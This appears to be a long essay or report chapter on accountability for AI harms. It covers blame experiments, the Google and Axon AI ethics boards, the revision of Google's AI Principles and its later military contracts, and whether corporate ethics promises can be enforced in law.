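Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that blaming a machine does not have to protect its maker. They accept that institutions can use an algorithm to avoid blame, but say that public anger at the algorithm can also show investigators where to look. For instance, the complaint that "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" points to a decision to take control away from people. They have not tested this proposal. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that blame will not shift to the company by itself, because many participants who stopped blaming the AI did not blame the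 company instead.

### What a company says after a failure

The experiments described so far varied who or what did the harm. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) varied the company's reply in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*. They told 586 Americans about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed, and showed them a news report that blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed customers for misusing the chatbot. For half the participants, the denial also expressed sympathy with customers.

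When the airline's denial expressed sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 on a seven-point scale, regardless of whom the news report had blamed. Without sympathy, the average was 4.0 if the report had blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed anyone else. Apparently, a company can shift blame to its customers with less damage to its reputation if it expresses sympathy. The delivery-robot company in the opening example also expressed sympathy before it spoke of trade-offs. But every participant read a denial, so the experiment cannot show whether denying responsibility worked better than accepting it or saying nothing. It also measured reputation rather than blame, and people may like a company and still hold it responsible.

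Other findings suggest that false reassurances can worsen people's opinion of a company. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to judge an invented health insurer that covered less of a bill than they had expected. An insurer that had falsely said it did not use AI scored 2.1 out of 7 for general attitude, while one that had said so truthfully scored 3.4. Participants' sense of betrayal helped to explain this large difference of nearly one standard deviation.

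Much of the gap between the two insurers' scores has little to do with hypocrisy, though, because the insurers also differed in whether they used AI, which participants disliked in itself. An insurer that openly used AI scored 2.5. The one that used AI and lied about it scored about 0.4 points lower, or roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation. Falsely claiming to use AI made no difference.

De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports from his research that people do blame companies more after a failure if they had exaggerated what their AI could do. The two results are compatible, because a customer who relies on an exaggerated ability may get hurt, while a customer who wrongly believes that an insurer uses AI usually does not. De Freitas also finds that people are outraged by AI programmed to prefer some groups over others. Mercedes-Benz faced this outrage after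 an executive suggested that its cars would save their passengers first. A company can therefore lose public sympathy by taking part in a debate about a dilemma, at least if it gives an answer.

### From a blame rating to a verdict

None of these participants decided a real case. They read vignettes in which the facts were already settled, whereas the parties to a lawsuit spend years disputing such facts. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the developer had ignored its security tests, but a real victim's lawyers would first have to obtain the test results. Participants in these experiments also answered alone, usually online and for a small fee, and most were British or American. Joo collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT gave most people their first experience of talking to an AI.

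Jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The other side can attack a company's framing, which may weaken its effect, but deliberation may strengthen it if a confident juror adopts the framing and persuades the rest. A regulator applies a written standard and can demand documents. Public blame may still affect which cases a regulator takes up, but none of these experiments measured that.

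People may also judge companies differently when they have to reach a verdict. *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, published by RAND, describes a mock-jury experiment in which participants found corporations liable more often than equally wealthy individuals and awarded larger damages against them. The defendant's wealth made little difference, which suggests that people expect more care from a business. Nguyen and colleagues cite interviews and experiments by Valerie Hans in which people also held corporations to a higher standard, and were more suspicious of those who sued them. So a framing that lowers a blame rating by a few points might not change a verdict.

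The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study came closest to the real task, and some of them seem to have chosen percentages to get the result they wanted. In the last round, participants learned how their percentages of fault would affect the award. One raised the company's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51 after learning that a company with at least 51 per cent might have to pay the whole award, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story. Such changes were rare, at 10 out of 258 answers, but they show that a percentage of fault may also reflect what a juror wants the victim to receive.

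### The missing tests

A direct test of dilemma framing would keep the facts the same and vary only the company's statement about them. All participants would read the same account of the delivery robot's collision, followed by one of two statements equal in length and sympathy. In one, the company would say it was examining the robot's sensors. In the other, it would say society must decide which risks it accepts in return for fewer vans. Half of each group would also read the engineers' warning and learn that a manager had put off the repair.

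After a judge's instruction on reasonable care, participants would decide whether the company was negligent and how much it should pay. That verdict would be the main outcome. They would also rate each party's blame on separate scales, to avoid the problem in Joo's study. They would then say whether the city should pass a safety rule now or wait for a public debate, and choose three of ten questions for an investigator. If the framing works by diverting attention, those who read the statement about society should choose questions about the repair less often.

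With 1,600 participants, 400 in each of the four groups, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation on the blame ratings, both among participants who had seen the warning and among those who had not. If the statement about society made a finding of negligence less likely even among people who knew about the warning, that would strongly support the critics. If it did so only among people who had not seen the warning, the remedy would be to make companies disclose such documents, and the public debate would do little harm. If it made no difference, or annoyed people, critics would need another explanation of how a debate could reduce a company's liability.

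There also seems to be no direct test of whether a published ethics code or an ethics board changes how people blame a company after a failure. Studies of codes have instead tested whether they change software developers' decisions. People might take a code as a sign that the company is careful and forgive it more readily, or they might resent the broken promise, as some of Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's participants resented the insurer's lie.

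Another experiment could test this by using the same story with five versions of the company. The first would have no ethics programme. The second would have only a design award, to measure the effect of a generally good impression. The third would have published a promise to repair known faults before using its robots. The fourth would have an ethics board that was never told about the sensors, and the fifth would have a board that had recommended the repair and been overruled. Participants would answer the same verdict and rating questions as in the first experiment. The comparison between the two boards matters most, because a board that never hears about a fault may make the company look careful, while a board that recommends a repair creates a record that the company knew about the fault.

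## Company ethics boards: Google and Axon

Google and Axon, which makes police equipment, each appointed outside experts to advise on the ethics of its AI. Google dissolved its council in 2019 after nine days. Axon's board started in 2018 and influenced several of the company's decisions before most of its members resigned in 2022. Neither group could veto a product. Critics often call such boards ethics washing, because a company can advertise its advisers without having to follow their advice.

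### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) that the council would consider hard questions arising under the AI Principles, the ethical charter Google had published the year before. He gave face recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples.

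The eight members included an economist who studied privacy, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. NDTV quotes Walker as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set".

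A Google document (2019) gives the council's purpose in one paragraph and fills the remaining pages with the members' biographies. It does not say which products the members would see or what the company would do with their advice. 9to5Google (2019) reported that Google's own senior experts and executives already handled the most difficult cases.

The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, soon withdrew, saying that the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019) and wrote that by appointing her, Google implied that hers was "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion in its decision making" (Business Insider). Nearly 2,500 employees signed the letter. On 4 April Google closed the council, apparently before it had met, and added a note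 to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

The employees objected to one member, but others thought the council had too little power regardless of who sat on it. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who called membership an "unpaid, toothless position". In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a council needs authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change how Google developed its products. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student, concluded that organising by employees works. The employees had no formal authority over the council, but they could put pressure on Google because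 it needed them.

### Axon's advice on face recognition

Axon, formerly called Taser, sells stun guns, body cameras and software that stores police footage. When its ethics board first met in April 2018, more than 40 civil rights groups wrote to the members. The groups argued that live face recognition on body cameras would be unethical whatever safeguards Axon added, because mistaken matches could get innocent people killed. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join the board, but most declined, some partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

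The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board's eleven members worked. Axon promised to consult them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain its algorithms and the data it trained them on. It offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Members had to keep what they learned about a product confidential while it was in development, and afterwards if Axon abandoned it, but they could speak freely about products Axon had made public. They reported that the company had answered every request for information, although they once learned about a product only shortly before the meeting on it.

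In the early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how police forces used its products or feasibly monitor them for misuse. Board members replied that Axon already controlled some uses through its designs. They urged it to build products that were hard for police to misuse and that kept records for auditors. This advice worked against laundering because the members were asking Axon to answer for misuse, which it had left to its customers.

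The board then studied three possible uses of face recognition on body cameras: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. Even the first was complicated. A match might spare a driver a trip to the police station, but the members did not know how often drivers had to make such trips. They also doubted that a driver facing a police officer could freely consent to a scan.

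Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more errors with women, young people and people of colour, and the board wanted it kept off the market until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. It also said that no city or state should adopt the technology without an open democratic process, because reasonable people disagree about matters such as which photographs the police may search.

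The invented delivery-robot company also said that society must decide, but it would keep its robots on the pavement during the debate. Axon's board wanted Axon to hold back its product until the public had decided, which meant Axon would lose sales.

Axon accepted the advice. Complex reported that its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". California was then considering a legal ban, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. A company might make such a promise to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. If Axon hoped to do so, it failed, because California passed a three-year ban that autumn.

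### The armed drones of 2022

In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would use them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, but it also began a public report and set out the controls the trial would need if Axon went ahead.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan for Axon to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to AI surveillance cameras. In *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, Barrett (2022) quotes him as saying it was time to build the technology and "to begin a robust public discussion" about introducing it ethically.

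Nine members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also said they had warned for years against constant live surveillance. Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not voted against it.

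Axon paused the project and said its announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Barry Friedman, a law professor and one of the nine board members who resigned, replied that the supposed public dialogue was "really just jumping over the head of the board". Smith regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

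This comes close to dilemma framing. Axon's advisers had already examined a milder version of the idea and rejected it, and Smith then presented the general question as one the public had yet to discuss. But no drone had injured anyone, so he was not using the debate to avoid responsibility for a harm.

### Face recognition returns

In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers took part. The software compared faces with those of 6,341 people the police had marked as potentially dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious criminal warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of matches at the time, because trained staff reviewed them later.

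In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial early research, not a product launch, and wrote that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Axon had set the system to avoid false matches even if it missed some people on the list. This choice is consistent with the old board's view that false matches are the greater danger when police are looking for suspects.

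Axon has not shown that the technology meets the board's other conditions. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy, especially for darker-skinned people. Friedman asked the company to publish its evaluations and criticised it for going ahead with a willing agency without enough public debate or independent testing.

In 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that Axon had used Corsight's algorithm in the Edmonton trial. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The Edmonton trial lost a week to a system failure, and the police still had to report on the results before going further. Axon had not added face recognition to all its products. Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore*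 (2026) describes a talk in which an Axon product manager noted that the company's Fusus surveillance platform did not have it.

### Symbolic boards and boards with power

The two boards differed in what they could do.

| | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| See products before release | Google promised no such access | Yes, under a promise that Axon bypassed in 2022, according to the members who resigned |
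| Publish its advice | Google planned to publish a summary | Yes, but not confidential details of unreleased products unless Axon agreed |
| Delay or veto a product | No | Not formally, though Axon followed some of its advice |
| Survive a disagreement | No | It survived earlier rejections of its advice, but most members left over the drones |

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, offer a way to judge such arrangements from outside. They call an ethics office *symbolic* if it claims to promote ethical values but does not change what the organisation does, even if its members are sincere and give thoughtful advice. An office that is not symbolic has power, which they define with a theory of organisations from 1971. The office must meet three conditions:

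- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, for instance about how a new product will affect people or how regulators will react.
- The organisation cannot easily replace it.
- It is central, which means that its work connects with that of other departments and that the organisation's main work would quickly suffer without it.

They think a company will seldom need an ethics office this much unless it is under pressure. That pressure could come from customers, governments, investors or hard-to-replace employees.

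Biddle and colleagues suggest checking whether an ethics office has power by asking whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever withheld it, and whether other departments obey the office. They also ask about its budget, its access to information, whether its members can criticise the company, and whether they can lose their posts. A company that advertises its ethics office takes on an obligation to answer such questions. Biddle and colleagues treat a refusal to answer as a reason to suspect ethics washing, but not as proof.

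Google's council is their main example of a symbolic office. It was external and unpaid, and Google's researchers could have ignored its recommendations. No department depended on it, so Google could close it without disrupting other work. This is a fair judgement of the council's design, but Google never had the chance to follow or ignore its advice, so the case cannot show how a weak council affects a company's conduct.

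Axon's board is harder to classify. It helped the company decide about face recognition when nobody knew how the public would react or how soon the technology would improve. Its members together knew policing, civil rights law and machine learning, a combination few companies have on staff. Axon also began to schedule board meetings around its product plans. But no product needed the board's approval, and after nine of the 13 members left, Axon stayed in business and set up another advisory council.

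Under a strict reading of the third condition, then, the board was symbolic and so changed nothing, even though it helped keep face matching off Axon's cameras for six years. The resigning members also credited it with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Biddle and colleagues allow that an office has some power if it meets each condition to any degree, but read that way, their test does little to show how easily a company can overrule the office.

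Another of their categories, the *selectively committed* office, fits Axon better. Such an office has real influence, but the company ignores its own ethical commitments when they become inconvenient. Axon consulted its board about face recognition, then bypassed it when Smith wanted to respond quickly to a massacre. A company with such an office can still be ethics washing if its conduct falls too far short of what it advertises.

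Axon still advertises the restraint it showed in 2019. Smith argues that if anyone should explore face recognition, it should be Axon, because of its "strong ethics governance" and its practice of pausing when appropriate. He does not mention that an ethics board recommended the pause, or that most of the board's members later resigned. He says that the new council's insights informed the Edmonton trial, but he does not say what it advised or whether it could have stopped the trial, which Biddle and colleagues would ask.

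### Warnings as evidence in court

An ethics board's advice gives an injured person no right to sue. If a false match leads the police to arrest the wrong man, he cannot ask a court to enforce the board's recommendation, because it never bound the company. He may still be able to use the recommendation as evidence in a claim the law already allows.

A dated warning from a company's own advisers can help a plaintiff show negligence, because the company can then hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It can also help the plaintiff win punitive damages, which many American states allow if a company knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it. The plaintiff's lawyers can usually present the warning to prove that the company knew of the risk, though they would need other evidence to prove that the warning was correct.

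Confidentiality agreements would not normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over relevant documents, though a judge may restrict who sees them. The company would have a better chance of withholding the advice if its lawyers had requested it in order to give legal advice, since the law protects such communications.

A company can owe heavy damages if it knew about a danger and failed to fix it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision and badly burned a 13-year-old boy. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerously exposed, and the company could have fixed the design cheaply. Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives might have been similar evidence if Elaine Herzberg's family had gone to trial.

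Those warnings came from people who worked on the products. An ethics board usually writes in more general terms, so the company can more easily argue that nobody warned it of a particular fault. Axon could say that its board assessed the technology of 2019, that another company's improved algorithm now makes the matches, and that a person checks each one. Someone harmed by a false match in 2026 might find better evidence in Axon's recent statement about darker-skinned people than in the board's report.

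The prospect of a lawsuit may also change how companies use their advisers. A board that examines products early is more likely to influence them, but it leaves more evidence of what the company knew. A cautious company might therefore restrict its board to broad discussions, like those Google planned. Or it might seek a favourable opinion from the board and later cite that opinion as proof that it took care. A court should then ask what the company told the board, because approval is weak evidence of care if the members never learned about the fault.

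### Resignation instead of a veto

Defenders of advisory boards can point out that Axon's members stopped the drones without a veto. Only weeks after they voted against the company's small plan, Axon announced its larger one, but it paused that plan within four days, after they had resigned. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the members for taking a stand and also thanked the many people who had objected on social media, so the resignations may not have been the only cause.

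Resignation worked partly because Smith had announced the plan himself. If Axon had kept it secret, the confidentiality agreement could have prevented the members from explaining why they left. Members can also use the threat only once, because those who leave lose the access that made their criticism well informed. By 2025, Friedman had to ask Axon in the press for the kind of information it used to give his board.

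Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon bought a maker of military drones after the pause. The purchase does not prove that Axon resumed work on armed drones for schools, but it supports EFF's caution in calling the plan thwarted only "for now".

A formal veto would not have fully solved this, because a company that grants its board a veto can usually take it away. Laws can be temporary too, and California's ban on face recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023. But Axon could not repeal that ban, although it could decide when its own 2019 promise no longer applied.

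### What the boards did to liability

Both companies could prevent harm from their products because they decided what to build and sell. Police forces share responsibility for how they use Axon's equipment. Google and Axon created their own ethics boards and set the terms, and Smith used the language of public debate to promote the drones. All of this fits the critics' account of ethics washing.

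The evidence that either board reduced a company's liability is much weaker. Piper and Biddle et al. both criticise Google's council, but neither names a bill, lawsuit or investigation that it weakened, and the council hardly had time to weaken one. When Axon's board published its advice, legislators in California and Massachusetts were considering limits on face recognition. The board's members wrote that society cannot rely on companies to regulate themselves, and called on governments to act. California did act, but nothing shows that its legislators relied on the board. Outsiders could not enforce either group's advice, and on this evidence neither board replaced liability or led to it.

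Alberta's privacy commissioner said that the Edmonton police lacked her approval for their facial recognition trial, while the police maintained that they did not need it for a trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. A researcher at the University of Toronto argued that the trial had no legal basis. Ben Henderson, the chair of the commission that oversees the Edmonton police, disagreed. He said that his commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objections because it was only a test to collect data. The commission seems to have allowed the project more because it was called research than because of any appeal to an unresolved ethical question.

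## Company AI principles: Google since 2018

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google wanted the council it closed in 2019 to help it apply these principles. It deleted the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

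### Project Maven and the 2018 text

The principles followed a revolt by Google's staff over the company's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's process for choosing targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published the principles a few days later.

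Sundar Pichai called Google's AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not say how Google would be held accountable for following them.

The ban on weapons was also narrower than it sounded. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, so a general-purpose tool that an army used for targeting might not be banned. Google said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

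Still, the principles seem to have cost Google potential revenue. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

In 2024, Google DeepMind staff also invoked the principles in a letter about the company's military contracts, asking it to uphold them. Google told TIME that it did comply with them, and that Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, was not directed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence". Staff could not use the principles to force Google to end the contracts, but Google did have to defend its conduct as consistent with them.

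### What changed in 2025

The revised text, Google's *Our AI Principles*, has three headings in place of the original seven objectives and the list of exclusions.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First heading | "Be socially beneficial" | "Bold innovation" |
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Go ahead where benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
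| Weapons | No technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technologies "whose purpose contravenes" their widely accepted principles | Oversight "to align with" those principles |
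| Bias | "avoid unjust impacts on people" | "avoid unfair bias" |
| Accountability | "Be accountable to people", with "relevant explanations, and appeal" | "human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| Privacy | "opportunity for notice and consent" | "Promoting privacy and security" |

Google kept the test of benefits against risks almost word for word. This was always the easiest part for Google to satisfy, because Google itself weighs the benefits and risks. Outsiders could more easily check the bans on weapons and unlawful surveillance by comparing a product with the text.

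In 2018, international law limited what Google would build. In the new version, it is only one of several things that oversight should align with. Another is "user goals", and when the user is an army, those goals may be exactly what critics object to. The new version also omits the offer of explanations and appeal. Google never created a body that could hear an appeal, but that offer was the closest the principles came to accountability in Bovens's sense.

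Google's blog post *Responsible AI* gave three reasons for the revision: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and democracies ought to lead in a global competition over AI. The last reason might justify more defence work, but none of them explains why Google dropped the clause on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. The post also didn't mention that Google had removed the list, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out.

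*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, called the revision a broken promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had co-written the announcement, but he later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, a former research scientist, reports the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an account of his campaign inside the company. Hassabis may have meant the weighing of benefits and risks, which had hardly changed, but the remark is wrong about the published text.

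### Defence work since the revision

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly.

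Google still turned down some weapons work after deleting the ban. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its proposal was among those that had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's 2025 post had kept the original principles' distinction between custom development and general-purpose technology that anyone can get. Software for drone swarms falls into the first category and Gemini into the second.

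The distinction does little to limit what a customer does with the general product. On Monday 27 April 2026, about 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him not to let the military use Google's AI for classified work. Google signed a deal allowing this at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* later named Google as one of eight companies with such deals.

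According to the agreement, Google's technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, and it "should not be used for" either purpose. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, added that if a technical safeguard blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove it. The company also has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A spokesperson told the newspaper that Google remained committed to the "consensus" against such uses. A consensus does not commit any particular party, whereas in 2018 Google had written about what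 it would do itself.

Voters can remove a government but not a technology company, so Google's defenders have a serious argument that elected officials should decide what an army may lawfully do. But the law leaves gaps. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. A company that leaves these decisions to the government must still explain why, as must the department chair who honestly delegates to a committee. Google never announced the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat.

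The government was also pressing companies to accept its terms. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and barred its services from government use, a decision that a federal judge overturned in August 2026, The Intercept reports. Google could therefore say in April that refusing would harm its business. But it had deleted its own ban more than a year earlier, when there was no known ultimatum of this kind.

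Several differences may explain why the staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Thousands of employees had signed the petition against Maven, but the 2026 letter had only about 1,000 signatures by early May. The later protesters also could not accuse Google of breaking its current principles, so Turner relied on older promises, including a 2018 pledge by Hassabis and other senior staff not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He had also drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms, and says the senior policy staff who received them never replied.

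Turner left in June. In October another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Sam Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In its own 2026 report on responsible AI, Google describes the work as still "guided by our AI Principles" and adds that it updated them to reflect its latest understanding (Google 2026).

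### Principles elsewhere

Google published its AI principles when many other organisations were publishing theirs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of guidelines from around the world, found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The 84 include Google's principles and the German commission's report on self-driving cars.

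| Principle | Documents that include it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and documents that used the same word often meant different things by it. Responsibility is the clearest example. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under responsibility if it mentioned responsibility, accountability, liability or "acting with integrity". They found that the documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability and named very different parties as responsible, from individual developers to whole industries. An injured person can bring a liability claim to court but can't enforce a promise of integrity, so the count of 60 out of 84 reveals little about how many issuers were prepared to answer for harm.

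The survey predates ChatGPT and the European Union's move from guidelines to legislation. It describes only what organisations wrote, so it cannot show whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, affects people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about decisions at work, on matters such as collecting users' data and reporting a problem. They found no statistically significant difference between the decisions of participants told to consider the code and those of participants who had not seen it.

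A study of 168 people in two roughly equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations on any one story, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. But other research also gives little reason to expect a large effect from reading a moral text. In a 2008 experiment, people cheated less on a paid test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues coordinated a repeat in 2018, with 4,674 people in the main analysis, and the reminder did not reduce cheating.

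There seems to be no newer experiment of this kind with people who build today's AI systems. A new one would also need to test what happens when staff can quote a code to their managers, which McNamara and his colleagues did not examine. Google's employees objected to Maven without a written code, but once they had one, they could use it to question later contracts, as the DeepMind staff did in 2024.

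### When a promise becomes enforceable

While a published principle stands, American law gives some people ways to act on it if the company breaks it.

**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Google, for example, told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would stop it from tracking them with advertising cookies, then bypassed those settings. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case not to misrepresent its privacy practices. For a first deception, the agency can often do little more than order the company to stop.

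The promise about cookies was specific and concerned users' own data. To act on the weapons pledge, the FTC would have to show that the pledge influenced people's choice of Google's products and that Google broke it before withdrawing it. That would be very hard to show, because Google withdrew the pledge in February 2025 and signed the known contracts later.

Under securities law, investors can sue a company if it knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that matters to the value of its shares and they lost money when the truth came out. A code of ethics rarely counts as such a statement. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken the company's standards of conduct. The share price fell and shareholders sued, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because it regarded the code as a set of aspirations, which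 cannot be true or false in the way a factual claim can.

Investors' lawsuits are more likely to succeed when they challenge statements of fact. In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. Investors sued, an appeals court allowed part of the case to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Google had secretly built weapons while its pledge was in force, the pledge might have counted as a false statement of fact. Even then, investors would have to show that they had lost money, and defence contracts normally bring money in.

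A promise binds a company if it is part of a contract with someone who gives something in return. According to Hassabis, the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of the lab's technology. Turner regards the Pentagon deal as a breach of this founding promise. If the clause was still in force, the people who could enforce it were the parties to the sale, including Hassabis, who now runs the lab for Google. Parties to a contract can also agree to change it. An engineer who joined because of the promise, or a civilian whom a later system injures, would normally have no claim under someone else's contract. If the Pentagon had agreed in its contract with Google that it "shall not" use Gemini for mass surveillance, Google could have treated such use as a breach.

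**Reasonable care.** A victim who sues for negligence can use a company's promise as evidence of what careful companies do. Suppose the delivery-robot company had announced that it never sends out a robot with a known sensor fault. The injured woman's lawyers could show the jury this promise next to the engineers' report. Courts do not usually treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, because that would punish firms for aiming higher than the law requires. But the promise would make it hard for the company to argue that the repair was impractical. If most of its competitors had made and kept the same promise, her case would be even stronger.

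A company can be held liable for carelessness even if its whole industry is equally careless. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Someone injured by military use of Gemini would face further obstacles, because American law protects contractors from many claims over equipment built to the government's specifications.

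Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. Google's 2018 list was specific enough for a lawyer to compare with the company's conduct, but most of the 2025 text is not. No evidence shows that Google revised the list for that reason. Legislators can weaken the incentive by requiring companies to publish specific safety plans, as some American states now do.

### Industry money and AI ethics research

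Rodrigo Ochigame, a former AI ethics researcher at MIT's Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that the technology industry promoted the whole subject of AI ethics to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. In his view, companies will accept voluntary principles, or moderate laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that would ban or sharply limit a profitable technology.

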